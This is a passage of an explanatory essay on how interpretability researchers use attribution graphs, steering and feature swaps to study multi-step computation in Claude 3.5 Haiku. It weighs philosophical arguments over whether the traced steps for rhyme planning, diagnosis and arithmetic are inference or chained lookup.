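# Planning, diagnosis and arithmetic inside language models: inference or retrieval plus lookup?

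## How researchers trace steps inside a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, and the resulting procedure exists only as those weights, not as steps written out by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover this procedure by working out what the numbers inside a model represent and how they affect one another.

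In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies on its lightweight commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. The paper traces, among other things, how the model picks a rhyme word before it writes the line that ends in it, how it gets from a patient's symptoms to a useful next question by way of a disease not named in the prompt, and how it adds two numbers. On one reading, the model's internal representations take part in something like inference, in which a later goal can shape earlier steps. On the rival reading, every case consists of retrieving stored facts and looking up entries in stored tables. The baseline for both readings is a simpler case from the same paper, in which the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, apparently by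 way of Texas. How much we can conclude from these cases depends on how researchers find such steps.

### From text to the next token

The model handles text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, or special characters such as the line break. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe this starting vector as a first attempt at interpreting the token that ignores the words around it. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Researchers call the running total at each token's position the residual stream.

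The stack alternates between attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention layer moves information between positions. The token "bank" might suggest a financial institution, but if "water", "mud" and "fish" appear earlier in the passage, attention can bring in that information and shift the token's vector towards the bank of a river. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a set of weights for the earlier positions, called its attention pattern, and copies information from them in those proportions. An MLP works within one position. It consists of many simple units, called neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and applies a function to the total that works roughly like a threshold.

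After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. One complete run, called a forward pass, yields one token. To write a sentence, the model adds each new token to the text and runs again. Later runs can use attention to access what the layers computed at earlier positions.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in a single pass, without writing the word "Texas". If the model uses Texas as a step, that step is a pattern of numbers somewhere in its layers.

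### Features and probes

Looking for that pattern in individual neurons mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap. This works partly because a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions nearly at right angles to one another. Beckmann and Queloz cite an estimate that 100 dimensions can hold about 100,000 vectors at angles between 88 and 92 degrees. It also works because only a few concepts matter in any given passage, so the overlaps seldom cause problems.

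Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that responds to one recognisable thing, such as "Texas" or "number ending in 5". Beckmann and Queloz recount the best-known example, from an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form. An argument about the feature's part in the computation needs evidence of both what activates it, as in the first finding, and what it causes, as in the second.

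A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read information off a model's activations, such as whether the text concerns Texas. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review and replication by researchers from five organisations, list honesty, positions in space and time, and the state of a game among the things that probes have detected. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect "Texas" in the activations at the word "Dallas" even if the model reached the answer "Austin" by a different route. Researchers also have to think of a concept before they can train a probe for it. With the method behind the Haiku case studies, they instead start with a large inventory of features that nobody specified in advance, and trace which features acted on which.

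### Building an attribution graph

That method produces an attribution graph, which is a diagram showing, for one prompt, which features influenced which others on the way to the model's output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion methods paper, explains how to build one.

It begins with a transcoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had explored this device as a way round the tangle of neurons in an MLP layer: a second, wider network learns to produce the same output as the layer from the same input, under a penalty that keeps most of its units silent at any moment. The units that do become active tend to respond to recognisable things, and they are the features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later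 one. In symbols, if x is the residual stream at a given layer, the feature activations there are

a = JumpReLU(W_enc · x),

which is a weighted sum for each feature that counts as zero unless it clears a threshold. The transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is then

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′),

where the sum runs over layer ℓ and all the layers ℓ′ before it. Training pushes down the gap between ŷ and the real MLP output, and pushes down feature activity at the same time. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its reconstructions miss the real outputs by a normalised error of 21.7%.

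The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. Many models repeat and amplify the same information over several layers, and a single-layer transcoder represents this as a long chain of nearly identical features. When a prompt asked which country is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb, the single-layer version gave one path with seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version combined them into features at the first layer.

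The researchers then replace the model's MLP neurons with the transcoder. This produces the replacement model, which is easier to read than the original but only a fairly rough approximation of it. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models for a small 18-layer research model on a set of passages from which they had removed the easy cases. The best one gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the passages. Small errors at one layer grow as they pass through the next.

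To study one prompt, the researchers correct the approximation for that prompt alone. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, they add the difference back as a fixed quantity. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no interpretable meaning and whose origins the graph doesn't show. The researchers also record the attention patterns and the scaling factors that keep the vectors at a standard size from the real model's run, and hold both constant. The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Identical outputs therefore don't guarantee that the two models compute them in the same way.

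Fixing the attention patterns also limits what a graph can explain. A graph can show that information travelled from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why an attention head took it from there. Sometimes that is the main thing to explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. The paper extends the method to show this, by breaking down each head's choice of position into pairs of features. The original Haiku case studies did not use this extension.

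What the repairs buy is simple arithmetic. Once everything else stands still, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source node to a target node has the value

A = activation of the source × weight from source to target.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and its weight onto a "Texas" feature is 0.5. The edge between them then has the value 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the word "state" adds 0.3 and nothing else contributes, the Texas feature's total input is 2.3, and the feature becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

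Even a short prompt can produce millions of such edges, so the program prunes the graph. It first scores each node's total influence on the answer, both direct and indirect. To do this, it rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to one, multiplies the values along every path from a node to the output, and adds up the results. It keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, then prunes the edges in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues report that this leaves about ten times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges. Researchers who work on open models use a similar method. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a limit of 7,500 feature nodes per graph, applied before closer analysis.

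In the last stage, a researcher labels each feature by judgement, after looking at the passages on which it is most active and the tokens whose probability it raises. Features near the input usually respond to particular words. Features near the output are easiest to describe by the output they promote, hence labels like "say Austin". Those in between are more abstract. The researcher then groups features with related meanings into a supernode and draws it as a single box. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the model completes the acronym of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. They go into one box because only the initial D matters for this prompt and all three feed the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. *Automated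 Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

### Checking the graph in the real model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the real one. Researchers test it by changing activations inside the real model and observing the effect. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations or subtracts it. Ablation sets the feature to zero. Patching copies in activations from a run on a different prompt.

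Lindsey and colleagues mostly use a strong form of steering. To inhibit a supernode, they set its features to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero often changes the output too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism, so the rest stays active unless the researcher overcompensates. They admit that the choice of strength is somewhat ad hoc.

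Some results of such a test are nearly guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of some word. If a researcher suppresses A, B will almost certainly fall, because the edge from A to B comes directly from the weights that connect them. The useful test is whether C and the word's probability fall too. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence, and they fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

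### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Earlier studies used questions that take two facts to answer. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) reports a test whose prompts described someone, such as Stevie Wonder, without naming him and then asked for his mother. In about 70% of cases, switching to an indirect description raised a measure of how strongly the later layers recalled the unnamed person. A correct final answer, however, is limited evidence that a model combined the two facts. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer correctly just because her name and the country's often appeared close together in its training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) focuses on this problem and argues that tests should exclude cases where a model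 can bypass the middle step, which in this example is finding the year of her birth.

The same worry applies to the Dallas question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, raises the possibility that the model saw this question in training and learned to output "Austin" without connecting Dallas to Texas.

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku assigned "Austin" a probability of 98%. Lindsey and colleagues sorted the important features in the graph for this prompt into supernodes. The "capital" group contains features for the word itself and others for the idea, including one that responds to words for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. A "say a capital" group raises the probability of the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" group contains features for various topics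 related to the state, none specific to Dallas or Austin. A "say Austin" group raises the probability of "Austin" specifically, and one of its features responds to landmarks in central Texas.

The graph shows two paths that converge on "Austin". In one, the Dallas features and, to a lesser extent, the word "state" activate the Texas group. In the other, the "capital" features activate "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" then jointly raise the probability of "Austin", partly by affecting the output directly and partly through the "say Austin" group.

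Inhibition experiments supported this. When the researchers set the Dallas features to minus two times their original value, activity in the Texas and "say Austin" groups collapsed, while "say a capital" stayed nearly the same. The model then answered with capitals of other states, Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Inhibiting "capital" reduced activity in "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital" itself, the model continued the sentence with words that were not capitals.

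The most informative experiment replaced the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt, with Oakland instead of Dallas, and found a matching graph in which California features replaced the Texas features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this on the unchanged Dallas prompt with features from prompts about other cities.

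| City in the other prompt | Features put in place of Texas | Strength of injection | Answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

No training text says that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Constantinople, so a memorised sentence cannot account for the last row. The later part of the computation evidently takes whatever place replaces Texas and outputs its capital. Places that were not American states all needed four times the injection strength that states did, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that their features fit less naturally into the mechanism this prompt activates.

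The graph also contains a shortcut, a direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" that does not pass through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues state that two-step and shortcut reasoning coexist here. The prompt still contained "Dallas" during the swaps, so they show that the shortcut is too weak to keep the answer at "Austin" once the middle step points elsewhere. They do not measure how much the shortcut contributes in an ordinary run, because the researchers pushed the Texas features well below zero instead of just removing them. The edge may also be partly an artifact of the cross-layer transcoders used to build the graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that such transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. Still, the joint replication found both routes in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker open model from Google,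 with Texas features followed by "say Austin" features as well as direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Dallas is one of the successes. For this one sentence, the graph, inhibition and swap together are strong evidence of an internal middle step. They establish two-hop retrieval, in which the model answers by chaining two stored facts. Each hop may be only a learned association.

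### What the Texas features do

The inferential role of a representation is what leads to it and what it leads to. In this prompt, "Dallas" and, to a lesser degree, the word "state" activate the Texas features, which raise the probability of "Austin", provided that something else has led the model to name a capital. Removing the cause deactivates the features, and replacing them with California features changes the output to match. The role belongs to the features in a context and need not involve everything they respond to. One of the Texas features responds most strongly to passages about law and government in the state. That association has no noticeable effect in the Dallas sentence, though it could matter in a question about a Texan court. Philosophers have built theories of meaning on roles of this kind, and Beckmann and Queloz draw on those theories when they ask what makes a feature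 a representation, but the simple definition is enough for comparing one feature with another.

By that measure, the Texas step does little. One fact leads to it, it leads to one more, and the answer comes out in the same forward pass. The intermediate steps in planning, diagnosis and arithmetic seem at first to do more. The features for a rhyme word are active at the line break, before the model writes the line that the word will end. The features for a suspected disease are active before a question about a symptom that the patient has not mentioned. When the model adds two numbers, it produces a rough estimate of the total and an exact last digit on separate paths, and must combine them into one number. Does a planned rhyme, a suspected disease or a partial sum do anything in the model that the Texas step does not?

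## The case that these features play richer roles than a recalled fact

On one view, the features for a planned rhyme, a suspected disease and a partial sum all belong to a larger pattern of reasons and consequences, whereas the Texas features pass on a single fact. Beckmann and Queloz give the fullest defence of something like this view. They build on an older philosophical idea that a concept is defined by its role in thinking.

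### Theories that tie meaning to role

The usual example is the word "and". Someone who accepts "it is cold" and "it is wet" can conclude "it is cold and wet", and from that can conclude either part. According to conceptual role theories, anyone who reasons with a word in this way means "and" by it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) grants, for the sake of argument, that language models follow these two rules. But the paper points out that the theory works best for logical words, because they don't refer to anything in the world. "Texas" refers to a particular state, and it is harder to see how reasoning alone could connect the word to that state.

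The philosophers who extended the idea to ordinary concepts disagreed about what to add. Gilbert Harman included a concept's whole role in perception, inference and action, along with its relations to things outside the head. Ned Block proposed two factors, the role inside the head and the relation to the world that makes a thought true or false. Christopher Peacocke gave a narrower account, in which having a concept means finding certain transitions compelling without needing a further reason, as most people do when they go from "cold and wet" to "wet". On this account, not every stray association is part of the concept.

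These theories imply different tests for the Texas features. On Harman's theory, an attribution graph already partly describes their content, since it lists causes and effects. On Block's, the graph describes at most half of their content. On Peacocke's, only a few transitions would count toward their content, perhaps the one from "in Texas" to "in the United States", and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to find a transition compelling.

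Piantadosi and Hill applied Harman's theory to language models in 2022. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether the theory fits them, on the grounds that their inferential patterns don't resemble the processing Harman had in mind. That may be right, but this objection concerns what happens inside the models, so experiments on their features can provide evidence for or against it.

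Robert Brandom's version is about norms. He holds that to have a concept is to be answerable for what follows from using it. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things, but Brandom denies that it has the concept, because it doesn't treat the squawk as committing it to the claim that the thing is coloured, or as ruling out that it is green. Many of the steps in question are what Brandom calls material inferences, which are good because of their content rather than their logical form, like the step from "Dallas is in Texas" to "Dallas is in the United States". *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) explains that these inferences count as valid to the extent that a community of speakers endorses them.

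Beckmann and Queloz describe two ways a feature could be subject to norms. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge a use right or wrong, and people routinely judge the outputs of language models. Others think a state has the function of representing something if a selection process gave it that function. Training is such a process, so a Golden Gate Bridge feature that becomes active for the wrong bridge would be in error. Neither account provides the speaker Brandom wanted, one who takes on the commitments. But this problem is the same for a planned-rhyme feature as for a Texas feature, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

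### When an internal state counts as a representation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things that researchers call a "feature". The vehicle is the direction or unit in the model's activity, and the content is what the vehicle stands for. An attribution graph shows vehicles and their effects. The content, if there is any, explains those effects. For example, a pattern of activity promotes "Austin" because it stands for Texas.

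Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state R of some system to represent a thing z. The first is that R carries information about z, which means that the two have positive mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) > 0.

Here H(R) is the entropy of R, which measures how unpredictable its value is, and H(R | z) is how unpredictable it remains once we know z. Next, the system must be able to exploit this information, so that its behaviour towards z can depend on R in a way that fits what R stands for. Exploiting it must also enable behaviour that is robust to small changes in circumstances. Finally, R must play a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents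 the streets and not the ink, because nobody finds their way by the ink.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers a different source of content, structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside the system. Such correspondences are easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match, by chance, the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, which means that later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations and the system's success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the external ones.

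Beckmann and Queloz cite both Williams and Yetman for the requirement that a feature play a causal role and that the model exploit it in a way that explains the model's success. Only Williams requires the link to success. Yetman rejects it because someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost as reliably as someone else arrives, but still has a map. So on Yetman's account, even if a model's working diagnosis is wrong, the model could still have a representation of that disease that guides its questions.

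Williams's main evidence for sensitivity concerns capitals. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some models get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector at certain layers. Adding the same vector on other prompts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams holds that whether such a vector concerns actual capitals or only the words for them depends on what training rewarded. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone wrote about it, "Warsaw" would still be the most likely next word, but it would be the wrong answer. Training on text rewards the likely word, whereas later training on human ratings can reward the correct one, so a model that has had both is a better candidate for representing Texas itself.

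The Texas features do well by these standards because they carry information about the state, and the swaps showed that the answer depends on them. The conditions therefore apply to representations in general, including the baseline case of a recalled fact. A planned rhyme would have to do more than satisfy them to count as richer than that baseline.

They also fit a plan awkwardly. Yetman confines his account to states that are supposed to match how things are, and sets aside states like desires, which the world is supposed to come to match. A planned rhyme is closer to a desire, because the line doesn't exist yet when the rhyme's features become active at the line break. At that point they can carry information only about what the model will go on to write.

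### Four marks of a richer role

In the Dallas prompt, the Texas features have few causes and few effects. Another feature could play a richer role than these in one or more of four ways, each a matter of degree.

A feature could play a richer role than a recalled fact by combining several pieces of evidence. In the Dallas prompt, the Texas features are activated mostly by one word. A feature that combined evidence would depend on several clues, none sufficient alone, and would weaken if one disappeared or pointed elsewhere. The proposed example is the diagnosis prompt, in which features for preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder marked by high blood pressure, become active after a list of symptoms and test results. Counting the edges that lead into a feature isn't enough to show that it weighs evidence, because every feature adds up weighted inputs. The feature also has to respond to changes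 in the clues as a weighing of evidence would.

A feature's effects could depend on context. The Texas features show this to a small extent, since they lead to "Austin" only when other features indicate that the answer should be a capital. A feature with a richer role would lead to different next steps in different situations. Diagnosis is a natural example, because a doctor who suspects a disease asks about whichever of its signs nobody has reported yet.

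A feature could also have a goal-linked role, meaning that it represents an outcome and shapes the steps that lead there. The planned rhyme is the case for this role. The rhyme features are active before the words they influence, so nothing has to run backwards in time, but the model selects those words partly because of how the line will end. A goal-linked role requires backward planning, in which the words before the rhyme change to suit it. Forward planning alone would not be enough, because a word that the model selected at the line break and merely produced eight words later would be a recalled item with a delay.

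The last way a feature can play a richer role is to serve many tasks. Yetman disagrees with another philosopher, Harding, whose criteria tie each representation to a particular task. Yetman argues that a map of Toronto should help to explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. A more demanding test is whether the same features perform the same operation in tasks that look different. For example, features that add two numbers after a plus sign might also add them in a text that never mentions a sum. Responding to several topics is not enough, since the Texas features already respond to the state's laws as well as its geography.

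High scores on a test don't establish any of these marks. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One consults a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes

d = ½ · g · t²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It ignores air resistance and gets 76%. If understanding is a matter of performance, the table has more of it. If it is a matter of what the system has inside, the formula does, because it captures how distance depends on time. The argument for richer roles needs an account of the latter sort.

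### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping its connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

With conceptual understanding, a model connects different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. With state-of-the-world understanding, it connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It may also keep track of facts that change. Othello-GPT, a small model that learned Othello only from lists of moves, kept an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. With principled understanding, the highest tier, a model replaces a collection of stored facts with a procedure that generates them.

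Their main example of principled understanding is a one-layer model that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113. In this kind of addition, totals wrap round to zero at 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the model memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get new sums right as well. The researchers found that it was treating numbers as angles on a circle. To add a and b, it scored every candidate answer c by roughly

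score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where the sum runs over five values of k. Every one of the cosines reaches its maximum at the right answer. With k = 1 the peak is so broad that 12 and 14 score almost as well as 13. Higher values of k give sharper peaks, but more of them, in the wrong places. Only 13 scores highly on all five, so the total picks it out.

Beckmann and Queloz place planning, diagnosis and ordinary addition in this top tier, as evidence that such circuits also occur in large commercial models. They give planning and diagnosis only a line and don't argue for either placement. They also identify the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the studies they cite examined Haiku.

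By their own definitions, they place the diagnosis too high. The model has learned the link from a disease to its signs as a fact about the world, so the link seems to belong in the middle tier, alongside those from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The same two philosophers have since moved in this direction. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe the diagnosis as resting on content-specific connections, which justify trusting the model on this type of diagnosis in this type of case. They base broader trust on more general circuits, and their example from a large model is a circuit in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that adds months and hours as well as plain numbers. By contrast, they call Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59 a coalition of heuristics.

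The remaining case, the planned rhyme, doesn't fit either definition neatly. If Haiku has a general procedure for fitting a line to any last word, it belongs in the top tier, but a single couplet could not show that it has one.

Even in the earlier paper, Beckmann and Queloz concede much to the sceptics. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from verbatim memorisation to general procedures, which run in parallel with little central control. In the last moves of a game, for instance, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board, when simpler rules will do. They also cite researchers who found a circuit that handled the logical form of syllogisms correctly, though other mechanisms that responded to the content could outweigh it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument from the premise that all apples are "vegetations" than one from the premise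 that they are edible fruits.

Given this concession, a defender of richer roles can claim only that certain features play a richer role on certain prompts, and that the output depends on that role. The claim can't extend to language models in general reasoning through their features. Queloz and Beckmann make this explicit in the later paper, where they say a model understands something only if it reliably and correctly uses the sound parts of its circuitry and those parts control its output.

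### Is a causal step an inference?

Paul Boghossian holds that a person makes an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. If someone believes that it rained last night, and a blow to the head then makes her believe that the ground is wet, her second belief has a cause but she did not infer it. An attribution graph shows only causes. A feature with many inputs, or one that represents a goal, has more complicated causes and effects than the Texas features, but on Boghossian's account the added complexity does not make any of them reasons.

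One reply is that Boghossian's standard is too demanding. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out two less demanding theories. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a transition as an inference if it is produced by a rule in the system's architecture that depends on the structure of the representations and not on their subject matter. Such a system moves from "X is F" and "if X is F, then X is G" to "X is G", whatever F and G are. The diagnosis fails this test because its transitions depend on what preeclampsia in particular involves. Addition is more likely to pass, but the theory also requires representations with parts that the rule can operate on, and Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that transformers, the type of network behind these models, have only a limited ability to build them.

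Cameron Buckner's more accommodating theory treats inference as a refined form of association, in which a creature classifies a situation by its similarity to earlier ones. His example is a population of lions that normally leave giraffes alone but have learned to attack one that is stuck in a sandy riverbed, where it can't kick. Such classification is close to the first two marks, combining evidence and depending on context, so the diagnosis fits the theory well if the experiments show that it has those marks. The Texas step does not obviously fit, because "Dallas" needs little interpretation in that sentence.

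Gottlieb and colleagues themselves conclude that language models, if they think at all, probably only associate. They base this on what it takes to change a transition. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may still feel ill at the smell after learning that the cause was poison, because reasons don't change an association. An association fades if one thing repeatedly appears without the other, or if a reward or penalty comes to outweigh it. They argue that further training on text works in the first way and training on human ratings in the second. Changing the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words doesn't act on any particular transition. They call talking to the model the trickiest case to classify, but they deny that it changes a transition by giving reasons.

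The argument is weakest on this last point. A new test result in the prompt can immediately change a model's leading diagnosis without any retraining. That looks more like a response to evidence than the slow fading of a link. The argument's defenders could reply that the new words simply set off different associations. The dispute would then be about whether the two descriptions differ in any other way.

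A more modest reply uses a comparison of their own. The visual system has to infer how far away things are, but nobody says that a person makes an inference whenever she sees. Similarly, some transitions between features could be inferential without the model itself inferring anything. This reply gives up Boghossian's sense of inference as something a thinker does and can do badly. It also leaves open whether Haiku takes high blood pressure to support its suspicion of preeclampsia. Steering can show that one led to the other, but it's unclear what experiment would show that Haiku takes one to support the other, especially since Boghossian denies that a thinker needs a separate representation of the support.

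### Can the features recombine?

Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), raises a different difficulty. Someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad must also be able to think that John is sad. More generally, a thinker can combine each of her concepts with all her other concepts of the right kind. A state that works only in a few familiar combinations would not count as a concept, however elaborate its role in them.

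The Dallas swaps provide some evidence of recombination, since the later part of the computation also worked with other places. But the researchers created these combinations by intervening in the model. The swaps also varied only the place, while Evans's constraint covers every combination. The syllogism result is evidence against free recombination, because the model handled the same logical form less well when the content was odd. People have this weakness too, so it can't by itself show that a system lacks concepts.

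A defender can reply that the constraint applies to concepts, whereas the claim about richer roles needs only representations. Yetman stays neutral on whether the representations in language models are concepts. This reply preserves the four marks but removes some of their philosophical support, because Harman, Block, Peacocke and Brandom were all explaining what it is to have a concept. It also leaves open the factual question of how far recombination goes. The case for a general role would be much stronger if researchers could add the features for a planned rhyme word while the model was writing a different poem, and the line changed to lead up to that word. If the features steered the line only in the poem where researchers found them, they would be tied to that context.

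## The case that it is all retrieval and lookup

A sceptic can accept every arrow in the published graphs and still deny that any of them shows inference. On this view, the features for a planned rhyme, a suspected disease and a partial sum differ from the Texas features only in how many stored associations connect to them.

### Lookup and its composition

A lookup table pairs each of a limited set of keys with a stored value. Given one of its keys, it returns the value. Given anything else, it has nothing to return. One table might pair cities with states, and another might pair states with capitals:

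state: Dallas → Texas, Oakland → California, …

capital: Texas → Austin, California → Sacramento, …

Two-hop retrieval uses the output of the first table as the key for the second:

capital(state(Dallas)) = capital(Texas) = Austin.

A single table that pairs Dallas directly with Austin gives the same answer, and it corresponds to the shortcut in Haiku's graph. But chaining two tables takes less space. As an invented example, if a model stores 1,000 American cities and can answer ten questions about each city's state, direct tables need 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 entries. Chained tables need one entry per city and ten for each of the 50 states, or 1,000 + 50 × 10 = 1,500. Chained tables also account for the swaps. If a researcher replaces Texas with California between the two steps, the second table returns Sacramento. If the replacement is the Byzantine Empire, the table returns Constantinople,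 provided it has an entry for that empire.

A sceptic can extend this reductive argument to longer graphs. The weight on an edge depends on what the model learned in training and, where attention carries the information, on the attention patterns for that prompt. The graph holds those patterns constant, so the sceptic can read each edge as a stored association through which activity in one feature raises or lowers activity in another by a fixed proportion. The Dallas graph has a few of these associations, and the graph for a rhyming couplet has more. The sceptic argues that if chaining two associations is retrieval, chaining ten is retrieval too.

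### MLP layers as memories

Some of the support for this comes from older work on how MLP layers operate. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the calculation in such a layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V,

where x is the vector coming in and f works roughly like a threshold. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The better x matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to its output.

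"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested this reading on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 passages from the training text that matched the key best, and they found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. In the upper layers, for up to 3.5% of the values, the top prediction was the word that followed the key's best match in the training text. That share is small, but chance would give about 0.0004%.

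Ameisen and colleagues trained the features in an attribution graph to imitate MLP layers, so each feature has the same key-value form, with its input weights acting as a key and its output weights as a value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still gives knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what MLP layers do.

However, Geva and colleagues found more than ordinary retrieval. A table returns one entry, whereas a typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single memory. When a memory's top word did match the layer's, it was often a very common word like "the", or the passage was only a few tokens long. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual memories may store such frequent patterns ready-made. They also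 doubt that lookups and weighted addition explain the whole model. If they did, all the layers would more naturally encode words in the same way, but the lower layers seem not to. A sceptic who relies on this work has to count it as lookup when a layer combines hundreds of partial matches into a prediction that none of them stores.

### Blockhead

The philosophical support for this view dates back to 1981, when Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described a machine that philosophers later named Blockhead. Its programmers record every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin that way, picks one and types its next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Beckmann and Queloz observe that the deflationary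 view treats language models as real-world approximations of this machine, though they reject the comparison.

Block was arguing against the theory that intelligence is just a capacity for sensible behaviour. His example is meant to show that the processing behind the behaviour matters too. That is a reason to study attribution graphs, but it doesn't tell us how to judge what they show. He thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing. He suggests that this might have to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, but admits that he can't say much more.

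The machine is also impossibly large. If an hour allows 100 sentences, and there are 10¹⁵ meaningful candidates for each, the number of conversations is

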